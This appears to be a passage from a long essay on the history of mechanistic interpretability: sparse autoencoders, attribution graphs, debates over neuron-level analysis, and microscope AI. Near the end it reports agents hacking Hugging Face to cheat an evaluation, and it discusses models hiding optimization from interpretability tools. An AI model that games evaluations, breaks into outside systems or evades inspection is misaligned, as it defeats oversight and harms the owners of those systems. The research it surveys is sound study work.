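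The failure surprised them somewhat, because they had reasons to expect MLP neurons to be easier to interpret than those in InceptionV1. A nonlinear function applies to each neuron separately, there are many neurons, and information can bypass them through the residual stream. But the only neurons the researchers could readily form hypotheses about were about 5 percent of the way through a model, and these often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

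Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If those layers pass on much information, their outputs must overlap in the stream, which is called superposition. The researchers suspected superposition in the neurons too, and this suspicion guided their research for the next three years.

They first tried to train models without superposition by forcing almost all the neurons to be inactive at any given time. The neurons still did not have single meanings. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explained why, using a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Four situations are equally common, and each is followed by its own token, A, B, C or D. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average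 loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even though superposition is impossible with a single on-or-off neuron.

### Dictionaries of features

The team turned to sparse autoencoders, which replace the neurons with a longer list of learned features. *Towards Monosemanticity* applied one to the smallest model the framework could not handle, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. In March 2025, two Anthropic papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, connected features across the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

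| Project | Part of the model | Features | Reported success | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | 512 MLP neurons, the model's only MLP layer | 4,096 in the main analysis | 79% of the layer's benefit to prediction | how attention patterns form |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | residual stream at one middle layer | up to 34 million | at least 65% of the variance in activations | all other layers, and the circuits between features |
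| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | MLP layers throughout | 30 million | satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts tried | how attention patterns form |

The figures measure different things, so they do not show a decline. The 79 percent comes from comparing three versions of a model. Suppose its loss is 3.00 normally and 4.00 without the MLP layer. If replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy gives a loss of 3.21, the copy has kept 79 percent of the layer's benefit. The 65 percent measures how closely a copy matches the original activations, whether or not the differences affect the output. The quarter is the researchers' judgment of how often their method taught them something.

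Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a simple method, the autoencoder, to build their dictionary of features. More powerful methods might have recovered features that the model itself could not use. An autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so anything it can extract is more likely to be available to the model. The team was agnostic about whether networks are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also looked for a simple measure of how well an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory.

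The features were clearly easier to interpret than the neurons they replaced. One neuron in the small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Most of the features had recognizable meanings, which the researchers could check by tracing the features' effects on the model's next-token predictions. This check is fairly independent because the autoencoder is not trained on those effects.

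In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features included one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for much more abstract subjects. But a recognizable label describes only part of a feature's behavior. Anthropic's researchers had mostly tested specificity (how often the concept is present when the feature fires) rather than sensitivity (how often the feature fires when the concept is present). In July 2024 they asked a newer Claude model to search 160,000 snippets of text for each of four concepts, and found that the features did not match their labels perfectly. Several features together seemed to cover a broad topic. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely for them to test its feature.

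The autoencoders also missed many features. Olah estimated that the largest one had found 13 million, including features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods. Yet Claude could answer questions about individual coffee shops and street corners. He estimated that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, so the model probably had at least a hundred times as many features, or well over a billion. He compared the missing features to dark matter, and thought that researchers might never extract the rarest of them without a much more efficient method.

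### Attribution graphs

To find circuits, researchers also needed to know how the features in a dictionary connect. In the 2025 papers, they trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features imitate what the MLP layers do rather than just copy their activations. They could then replace the MLP layers with these features and hold the attention patterns fixed, as Elhage and colleagues had done in 2021. For a single prompt, this makes the effect of each feature on the next linear again, so a program can draw a graph of which features led to the answer.

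In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for another state, the model named that state's capital, which confirmed that it used the middle step. This was the closest anyone had come to finding a circuit in a commercial language model comparable to the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1.

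The features were an imperfect substitute for the original layers. In a smaller 18-layer model, the version with transcoder features chose the same next token as the original about half the time. For the graphs, the researchers added correction terms that made up the difference on each prompt, but nobody knows what these terms mean. Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also can't explain why a head attended where it did, which is what makes an induction head interesting. The researchers said that even a satisfying graph captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

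An attribution graph also explains only a single response, whereas the vision researchers had wanted statements about the weights that would hold for every picture. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) attributes this difference to superposition. In the earlier example, three features are stored in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If a later neuron detects only the first feature, multiplying out the weights gives it a weight of 1 from that feature, but also −0.5 from each of the other two. These weights alone don't show whether the negative values are interference or real inhibition.

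In a graph for one prompt, only active features matter. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token in Claude 3 Sonnet, so two such layers would have at most about 90,000 pairs to consider. Describing all the connections between two dictionaries of 13 million features would involve about 170 trillion pairs, and interference could affect nearly all of them. Olah, Turner and Conerly wrote that avoiding interference weights had been their main reason for studying attribution graphs. The move to single prompts was therefore partly a retreat from the original aim, which they still held.

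### Olah's list of obstacles

Olah had taken stock a year earlier, in a note called "The Next Five Hurdles" in the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. If anyone had asked him in 2023, he wrote, he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. He now thought that researchers had made very significant progress on it and listed what remained:

- features that autoencoders fail to find
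- features spread over several layers
- superposition among attention heads
- interference weights
- the step from many small explanations to an account of the whole model.

The last of these is the problem that *Zoom In* had left open in 2020. Olah was still optimistic, mainly because researchers could work on all five problems at once, whereas superposition had blocked nearly everything else. Progress was uneven. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, reported only work in progress on attention heads in *Progress on Attention*, a year after making the problem a priority, and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

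A broader group, including researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, reached a similar view in September 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argued in its abstract that many problems had to be solved before the field could deliver most of its scientific and practical benefits, and that its methods needed both conceptual and practical improvements. The review thus attributed the difficulty partly to the field's basic ideas, whereas Olah had attributed it mostly to the amount of labor in 2021.

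### Google DeepMind changes course

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, by then led Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in March 2025 announced that it was giving them lower priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda at length that July, described him as having moved away from the hope of full reverse engineering. The new hope was that identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would be useful alongside other methods.

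In December the team extended the change to its work as a whole. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues (2025) said they had given up complete reverse engineering as their goal and would work on problems where they could measure success on current models. They answered the question of whether they were just giving up with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes".

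Their reasons were partly technical. Dictionaries left an error that showed no sign of disappearing. When the team made a dictionary larger, it picked up concepts that had previously been in the error, so the error contained real information. Removing a part of a model to see what it did gave unreliable answers, because other parts often compensated. Models had also begun to write long chains of reasoning and use software tools, and each token they produced became part of the input for the next. An attribution graph explains one token, which is a tiny step in such a process.

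Nanda and his colleagues thought that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behavior, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. They believed that all the successes in reverse engineering came from the clear part. This description also fits InceptionV1, which has many unexplained small weights.

The other reason was that the team no longer trusted its measures of progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the aim was to make the autoencoders' reconstructions more accurate, and had learned more by trying to use them. The team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change,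 simpler methods worked better. Autoencoders were better at suggesting things that nobody had thought to look for.

These tests count heavily against autoencoders as an all-purpose tool. They count less against reverse engineering itself, because a simple detector can beat a feature from an incomplete dictionary even if a complete description of the network exists. But the ambitious program relied on autoencoders to find the parts of a network, and nobody had a better method ready. Nanda and his colleagues wanted the ambitious work to continue as one approach among several, judged by what it made possible.

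### The replies

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), a post Gao described as a personal opinion and not the OpenAI team's. Gao argued that researchers were finding simpler circuits and describing them more faithfully, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. Gao also pointed to recent work on training models with very few connections, so that the circuit for a task is small enough to read. This approach addresses the cause of interference. The DeepMind team had already raised the main objection, that such models show no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete with ordinary ones.

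Others defended curiosity-driven research. Replying to Nanda at a workshop, Bau (2025) told the story of Murano's glassmakers in *In Defense of Curiosity*. Their craft was going through an upheaval in the 17th century that reminded him of the field's own. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team conceded that the most important discoveries might come from undirected work, but thought too many researchers were already drawn to it. Its members disagreed about how much of it to do.

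Another commenter, a longtime skeptic, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's deference to Olah. That seems too harsh, since even Christiano, who had doubts in 2021, found the early results better than he would have expected. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from later in December, argued that each camp was right about something important but was also missing something.

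The ambitious program continued into 2026 at both very small and large scales. A January post, *AlgZoo*, presented a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. Researchers had understood the curve circuit, which had about 50,000 parameters, so size alone does not determine whether people can understand a network. The curve circuit was easier to interpret because it was symmetric and detected something anyone can see. Later in 2026, Anthropic and others returned to studying individual MLP neurons.

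### Coverage compared with InceptionV1

Olah's last estimate was that people had reverse engineered about 30 percent of InceptionV1's neurons. No one has published a comparable figure for a large language model, and the percentages that have been reported measure different things. A dictionary can account for 65 percent of the variance in a layer even if nobody has examined most of its features. The figure of a quarter covers only the prompts that researchers chose to try, not everything a model can do.

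A fairer comparison uses Goh's 2019 standard, under which a readable version must be able to replace the original without loss. Neither line of work met it. The handwritten curve detectors recovered about half of the accuracy that InceptionV1 lost without the originals, and the transcoder version of the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The transcoder result covers the MLP layers of a whole model instead of ten neurons. But people wrote the curve detectors and knew what every weight was for, whereas the transcoder's features were learned in another round of training, and most had only a rough label, if any.

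The language work covered much more than the vision work, but in much less depth. Only the attention circuits in toy models were analyzed as thoroughly as the curve detectors, and those models lacked MLP layers, which hold most of a normal transformer's parameters.

Labor explains part of the gap. At one hour per feature, Claude 3.5 Haiku's 30 million features would take about 15,000 person-years, compared with three for the neurons of InceptionV1. If the true number of features is over a billion, the work would take more than 500,000 person-years. In 2023 Olah still hoped that families of features, like the curve detectors, would reduce the work. He had seen hints of them in neurons that responded to a particular word in a particular language. But he thought superposition would tend to scatter related features, making the families hard to find until researchers had separated the features.

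The alternative was to have AI systems interpret the networks, which Anthropic did in part when it used Claude to test its own features. Olah had called automation a fallback in 2021, and in *Interpretability Dreams* he accepted that it might prove necessary. But he added that people who rely on one AI system to audit another need some reason to trust the system doing the auditing.

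## Were single neurons the wrong thing to study in language models?

By 2023 most interpretability researchers had concluded that the MLP neuron was the wrong unit for studying language models, and they built the dictionaries and attribution graphs of the next few years on that conclusion. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to interpret than expected. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier and later studies used different models and different ideas of what it means for a neuron to have a single function.

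### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In 2022 Anthropic researchers tried to train models whose neurons would be easier to read. In an ordinary MLP layer, the nonlinear function treats each neuron separately. They replaced it with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i · e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature gives one neuron an input of 4 and the others 0, that neuron outputs about 3.8, almost the same as its input. If the network instead spreads the feature evenly, with an input of 2 to each neuron, each outputs only 0.5. Training should therefore favor representing features with their own neuron.

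In blind tests, the share of neurons that made sense at a glance rose from about 35 to about 60 percent in several models, but the new models predicted text less well. The researchers fixed this by adding an extra normalization step, which rescales a layer's outputs, and the neurons stayed as readable as before. They came to suspect that the fix worked partly by bringing back superposition, since rescaling can make a small output like 0.5 large enough to carry information again. If so, the confusing part of the computation had moved into weak activations, which a person skimming the strongest examples would not see.

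A year later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) said that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". A rater scored neurons and autoencoder features from 0 to 14 on how confident, consistent and specific an explanation of each could be. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which Cammarata explains as meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. But these neurons came from a very small model, where crowding was likely to be severe.

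In the same year, OpenAI tried to automate the job in a project that Cammarata started. Steven Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 passages of text with the activations of one neuron from GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted, from the explanation alone, how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of some text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation scored 1 and a useless one about 0.

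Over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata said that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Human-written explanations also scored poorly, so GPT-4's writing was not the main problem. Scores were lower for larger models, the opposite of what Olah had hoped in 2019.

A neuron with a low score could still have responded to one kind of thing, because an explanation can be right but too vague to predict the neuron's activation on every token. "Detects curves" was right but too vague in the same way for neurons in InceptionV1. Still, anyone choosing a unit of analysis in 2023 had good reasons to prefer autoencoder features.

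### Neurons with two signs

The neurons in most recent models differ from those in GPT-2 XL. Each takes two weighted sums of the residual stream instead of one, a gate g and a second value u, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a smooth relative of the ReLU:

activation = u · g / (1 + e^(−g))

| Gate g | Second value u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
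| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

The gate mostly determines whether the neuron fires, and the second value determines the sign. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so a strong negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a strong positive one. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles. An explanation that ignores the signs will mix the inputs for one pole with those for the other, and may make a neuron with two simple functions look incoherent.

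### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for one task, which can be done without deciding what the neurons mean. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the task was to make a verb agree with its subject, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". Harder sentences had another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

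For each neuron, the researchers compared its activation on a sentence with its activation on the same sentence with a singular subject made plural, or the reverse. They multiplied the difference by the neuron's effect on the model's preference:

score of v = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

Here x and x′ are the two versions of the sentence, and m is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They calculated the effect with the model's nonlinear parts held fixed, much as in the attribution graphs, but tested the resulting circuits on the original model. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activations.

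A good circuit has to pass two tests, faithfulness and completeness. Suppose the full model's logit for "are" is 4 higher than for the alternative, and this gap falls to 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average, a drop of 3.5. The first test sets only the neurons outside the circuit to their averages. If the gap is then 3.8, the circuit preserves 3.3 of the 3.5 logits, for a faithfulness of 0.94. The second test sets only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the gap falls to 0.7, then 0.2 of the 3.5 remains, for a completeness score of 0.06, where 0 is ideal.

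With about 200 neurons, Arora and colleagues got almost perfect scores on both tests, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features in circuits of similar size. Earlier comparisons had understated how well neurons work because they used the outputs of the MLP layer, which combine the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller. The rest of the improvement came from a better way of calculating scores.

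This result weakens a practical argument for dictionaries, since neurons are already part of the model and leave no reconstruction error. It doesn't show that neurons are readable, because 200 neurons could determine the form of a verb even if each had ten other functions. The rest of the model also stays in place, with every other neuron contributing its average output and the attention heads still moving information between words.

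The researchers addressed meaning more directly when they repeated the Dallas experiment from Anthropic's attribution graphs. Their program found 257 important neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

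These interventions are good evidence that the labels were right for the neurons they changed. But the diagram includes only 23 of the 257 neurons, which the researchers chose because they had clear descriptions. The case study therefore shows that some neurons have understandable roles in a recognizable chain of reasoning, but it provides little evidence about the typical neuron.

### Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B

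In October 2026, Cammarata made a much broader claim, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimated that roughly 90 percent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

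The 90 percent figure depends on a broad definition of "one job". A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards such cases as recursive generalization, a process he also proposed for vision models. The figure would be much lower if every response had to fit one short description.

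The audit also made mistakes in the other direction, sometimes counting a response of the *Titanic* neuron as unrelated when the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next, because the tool used only the preceding text. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures. He says the exact figure depends on how much weight weak activations get and on whether, say, related idioms in two languages count as one thing. He included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

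Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the figure higher. If 10 percent of poles lack a single job, then between 80 and 90 percent of neurons have one job at each pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron fail. Even those neurons may do two unrelated things, one for each sign. Counting poles separately is reasonable if later layers treat the signs differently, but the resulting "90 percent" is not the share of neurons with a single meaning, which the earlier studies tried to measure.

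The 0.3 and 1.7 percent from GPT-2 XL cannot be compared directly with the 90 percent from Qwen3-32B, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs help, because gated neurons and layers divided into experts encourage sparse activity. Running the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL and the 2023 scoring on Qwen3-32B would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

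### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis. Many of the measurements came in a November 10 companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and one shared expert processes every token.

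The researchers first checked how many activations the model needs. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. If the loss started at 2, this increase would mean that the model typically gave the correct next token about 6 percent less probability. The remaining neurons differ from token to token, so this doesn't mean that 92 percent of the neurons could be permanently removed.

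An average can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations. These are presumably the weak positive values a neuron produces when both of its inputs are negative, as in the last row of the table above. This suggests that some weak activations matter more than their size implies, as the SoLU researchers had suspected.

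To decide how many functions a neuron has, the team traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later neurons used its output, then grouped cases with similar circuits into "modes". A neuron that fires for cats and cars has one mode if the network handles both with the same circuit, and two if it does not. This makes the count depend less on whether a person can think of a link between cats and cars, though it still depends on how finely the researchers divide the groups. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The team also reported that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

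AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the team tested whether other models could use these descriptions:

- Given a passage on which the neuron fires and a random passage, a model could tell them apart with 95 percent accuracy.
- When the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a substitute could have repaired.
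- Models could write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 73 percent is the most informative result because it measures how well the description captures what the rest of the model uses. The 95 percent is weaker evidence, because someone who described a neuron for Texas cities as responding to "places in America" would do well against random text but badly against passages about Ohio. The studies of vision models had the same problem, since people's scores dropped sharply when the examples became less extreme.

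Tigges and colleagues acknowledge a similar pattern in language models, where a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3 percent of its range. The descriptions also work best there. Researchers can now describe quite precisely what many neurons do when they fire strongly, but they know much less about the rest of the range.

### What a neuron adds to the output

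Researchers can also interpret a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream rather than by what makes it fire. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), as part of a fellowship program at Anthropic. They used a tool called the J-lens to interpret neurons' output vectors, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

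One neuron near the end of Llama 3.1 8B looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output is consistent. It fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

The study tested whether the mixture of concepts in a neuron's output contains unrelated things. A neuron has only one output vector, so it always adds the same mixture, with a positive or negative sign. The "John" neuron passes the test even though it fires on unrelated subjects, and a later layer that receives "John" needs other information to determine which John the text is about. The finding is therefore narrower than a claim that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning.

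Shone and Dunlap answered two other objections to studying neurons. The first was that layers represent the same concept in different ways, which would make neurons in different layers hard to connect. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second objection was that models spread facts over many neurons. They agreed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that these neurons generally represented related concepts.

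| Study | What had to make sense | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the texts on which a neuron fires, to a human rater | median neuron scored 0 of 14 |
| Cammarata | the inputs to one pole, including related offshoots | about 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | the circuits that use a neuron | most have one mode, or one that dominates |
| Shone and Dunlap | the concepts that a neuron adds to the residual stream | two unrelated at once in about 1% of cases or fewer |

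Three of these definitions could count a neuron as clean even if the 2023 rater would have given it a low score. That does not make them wrong, because a researcher who wants to follow a computation needs to know a neuron's effects more than which texts activate it. The earlier work on vision had also checked incoming and outgoing weights. But only part of the improvement since 2023 is a discovery about networks, and the rest comes from better definitions of a clean neuron.

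### Reactions to the essay

Cammarata published the essay on October 15, and Nanda soon argued publicly that it used the word "readable" too loosely. *MIT Technology Review* collected more reactions on October 19. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized the article, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another thought it was the most important AI paper of the year. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

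Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Calling it a hunch was fair in October, when the 90 percent figure rested on preliminary audits, but is less fair since the November papers, which tested descriptions and interventions directly. His second criticism still applies, because none of these studies has explained even a large part of a model.

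Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right. Someone can know what most of the neurons detect without knowing how they work together to produce a particular answer, and Hilton appears to mean the second kind of knowledge. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far and, *Media Monitor* reports, said the news was neither unlimited nor a full solution.

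Goodfire also had money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That makes studies by people outside Goodfire more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the company's results. The work on neuron circuits came from Transluce and Stanford, and Shone and Dunlap worked at Anthropic, which had done more than anyone to promote autoencoders.

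### More neurons in larger models

The companion paper measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of ordinary, or dense, models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

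| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. If the relation between the two holds for the sizes in between, doubling the number of neurons increases the number needed per token by about 80 percent. A person reading one label per second without a break would need more than three days to read the labels of all the neurons that the largest model uses for a single token.

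That number is over 1,000 times larger than the 200 neurons in the circuit for verbs, but the two tests are very different. Arora and colleagues looked for what makes the model favor one form of a verb over another, and kept all the other neurons at their average values. The sparsity study set the other neurons to zero and required the model to still predict all kinds of text. So a choice between two verb forms can depend on a small circuit even if a very large number of neurons are at work on every token.

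inneratom-ai also questions whether the 8 percent figure is typical. The companion paper left the shared expert untouched, and when inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share kept under the same rule was about 18 percent. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced it to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. They looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on which token is being routed.

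The sparsity results challenge the idea that clean neurons will make large models manageable, since people would have more neurons to read for every token as models grow. Despite its title, the study does not test whether neurons are readable. A large model may use more neurons because it distinguishes more things, and each neuron could still have a clear function. inneratom-ai planned a separate study of labels to test the 90 percent claim.

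### What labels leave unexplained

Even if every neuron in Qwen3-32B had a correct label, researchers would still need to study the weights to explain the connections. Labels would only help them guess what a connection is for. The model has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, and a neuron can affect those in every later layer through the residual stream. That makes about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons, compared with 3.2 million between adjacent layers of InceptionV1.

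Labels on MLP neurons also don't explain the attention heads, so a complete list of what those neurons detect would leave out induction heads, for example.

Much of a model's knowledge must also be stored in combinations of neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, while Olah estimated that Claude 3 Sonnet had well over a billion features. Even if that estimate is far too high for Qwen3-32B, the model surely stores more facts than it has neurons. One neuron can help recall several facts without mixing concepts arbitrarily. The "John" neuron, for example, helps recall the name of a program and the name of an evangelist. Each fact depends on which other neurons are active, so an auditor who wants to find out whether the model stores a particular fact has to study the combination.

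Researchers also write and test labels on a limited range of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomed Goodfire's results but recalled that in 2021 Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse engineer language models to explain unexpected harmful behavior, and perhaps to anticipate it in future models. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situations that matter for this purpose. The Colorado neuron is a harmless example, since anyone who had seen only its common mode would be surprised when it fired for a tornado.

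Arora and colleagues list the number of neurons as the first limitation of their method. A reasonably complete circuit has too many for a person to interpret easily, so they want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups automatically. The number of connections is an even bigger problem. When they started from the 1,000 most important neurons for choosing between "is" and "are", they needed about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness above 80 percent. Checking the connections for this one task, at one minute each, would take a person about ten months of full-time work.

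## What became of the planned uses, from microscope AI to auditing?

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah had four uses in mind for neuron labels and circuits in 2019. In his order of importance, they were auditing models before release, designing them deliberately, giving them feedback on how they reach their answers, and studying them to learn what they had learned about the world (microscope AI). Developers mostly rejected microscope AI and built agents instead. Auditing became a normal part of their work, but auditors mostly use tools other than circuits.

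### Looking inside instead of asking

A microscope AI is a model that people use only by inspecting what it has learned. Olah explained the idea with Google Translate. People normally use the program for its translations, but a microscope would give them access to the knowledge of languages that the program must contain in order to translate. An oracle, a system that answers questions, differs from a microscope because people use it for its output.

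Cammarata coined the term "microscope AI". Olah credited much of the thinking to Shan Carter, who had led the work on activation atlases, and Michael Nielsen, with whom Carter had written an article in *Distill* about using AI to extend human thought. Olah had earlier compared visualizations of a network to a telescope. He wrote that people learn something about the telescope by using it, but that what they learn about the stars is the remarkable part.

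This approach is appealing for safety because a model that never acts has fewer ways to do harm. One reader of the 2019 post argued that the most important factor is whether a system takes the consequences of its outputs into account. A system that doesn't has no reason to manipulate anyone. Another reader asked why people couldn't train an agent, disconnect it, and inspect it in the same way. Nothing prevents this, but Olah thought that training by reward could cause many more kinds of accidents than training a model to predict data.

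In May 2020 Hubinger examined microscope AI alongside ten other proposals for building advanced AI safely. In his version, researchers would train a model to predict a dataset, using interpretability tools to check that it was only predicting and not pursuing goals of its own. They would then use the same tools to find out what it had learned, and people would use that knowledge to make decisions.

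Hubinger doubted that anyone could cleanly separate predicting from pursuing goals. A model that can answer "what is the best move for this player?" has to search for good moves somehow, so even a pure model of the world may contain something that optimizes. Interpretability tools would also have to detect this optimization before the model became able to hide it.

He saw less difficulty in training the predictor, since GPT-2 had already shown that large predictive models were practical. It was unclear whether people could extract the model's knowledge at a reasonable cost. The biggest uncertainty was whether people informed by microscope AI could compete with AI agents. Microscope AI cannot control a robot's hand or help with small decisions too numerous to pay people to make. Hubinger thought it might compete where a few very good decisions matter most, as in running a company or doing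 AI research.

Olah was more pessimistic. He mostly agreed with an essay by Gwern arguing that agents outcompete systems that only give advice, and he was betting mainly on the other three uses. He still had a little hope that the field might change direction. A group of developers with a long lead over its rivals might also rely on microscope AI for a while.

The field did not change direction. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Such an incident is possible only because developers give models tools and let them act. The commercial prediction that Olah accepted in 2019 was right, and microscope AI never became a serious alternative for the most capable systems.

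### AlphaZero's ideas and four grandmasters

People have nevertheless learned things by looking inside models. The most carefully measured case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed in 2022 that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations, although the network was never trained on human games. The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained to predict a known property from activations, so a probe can find only what someone already knows to look for.

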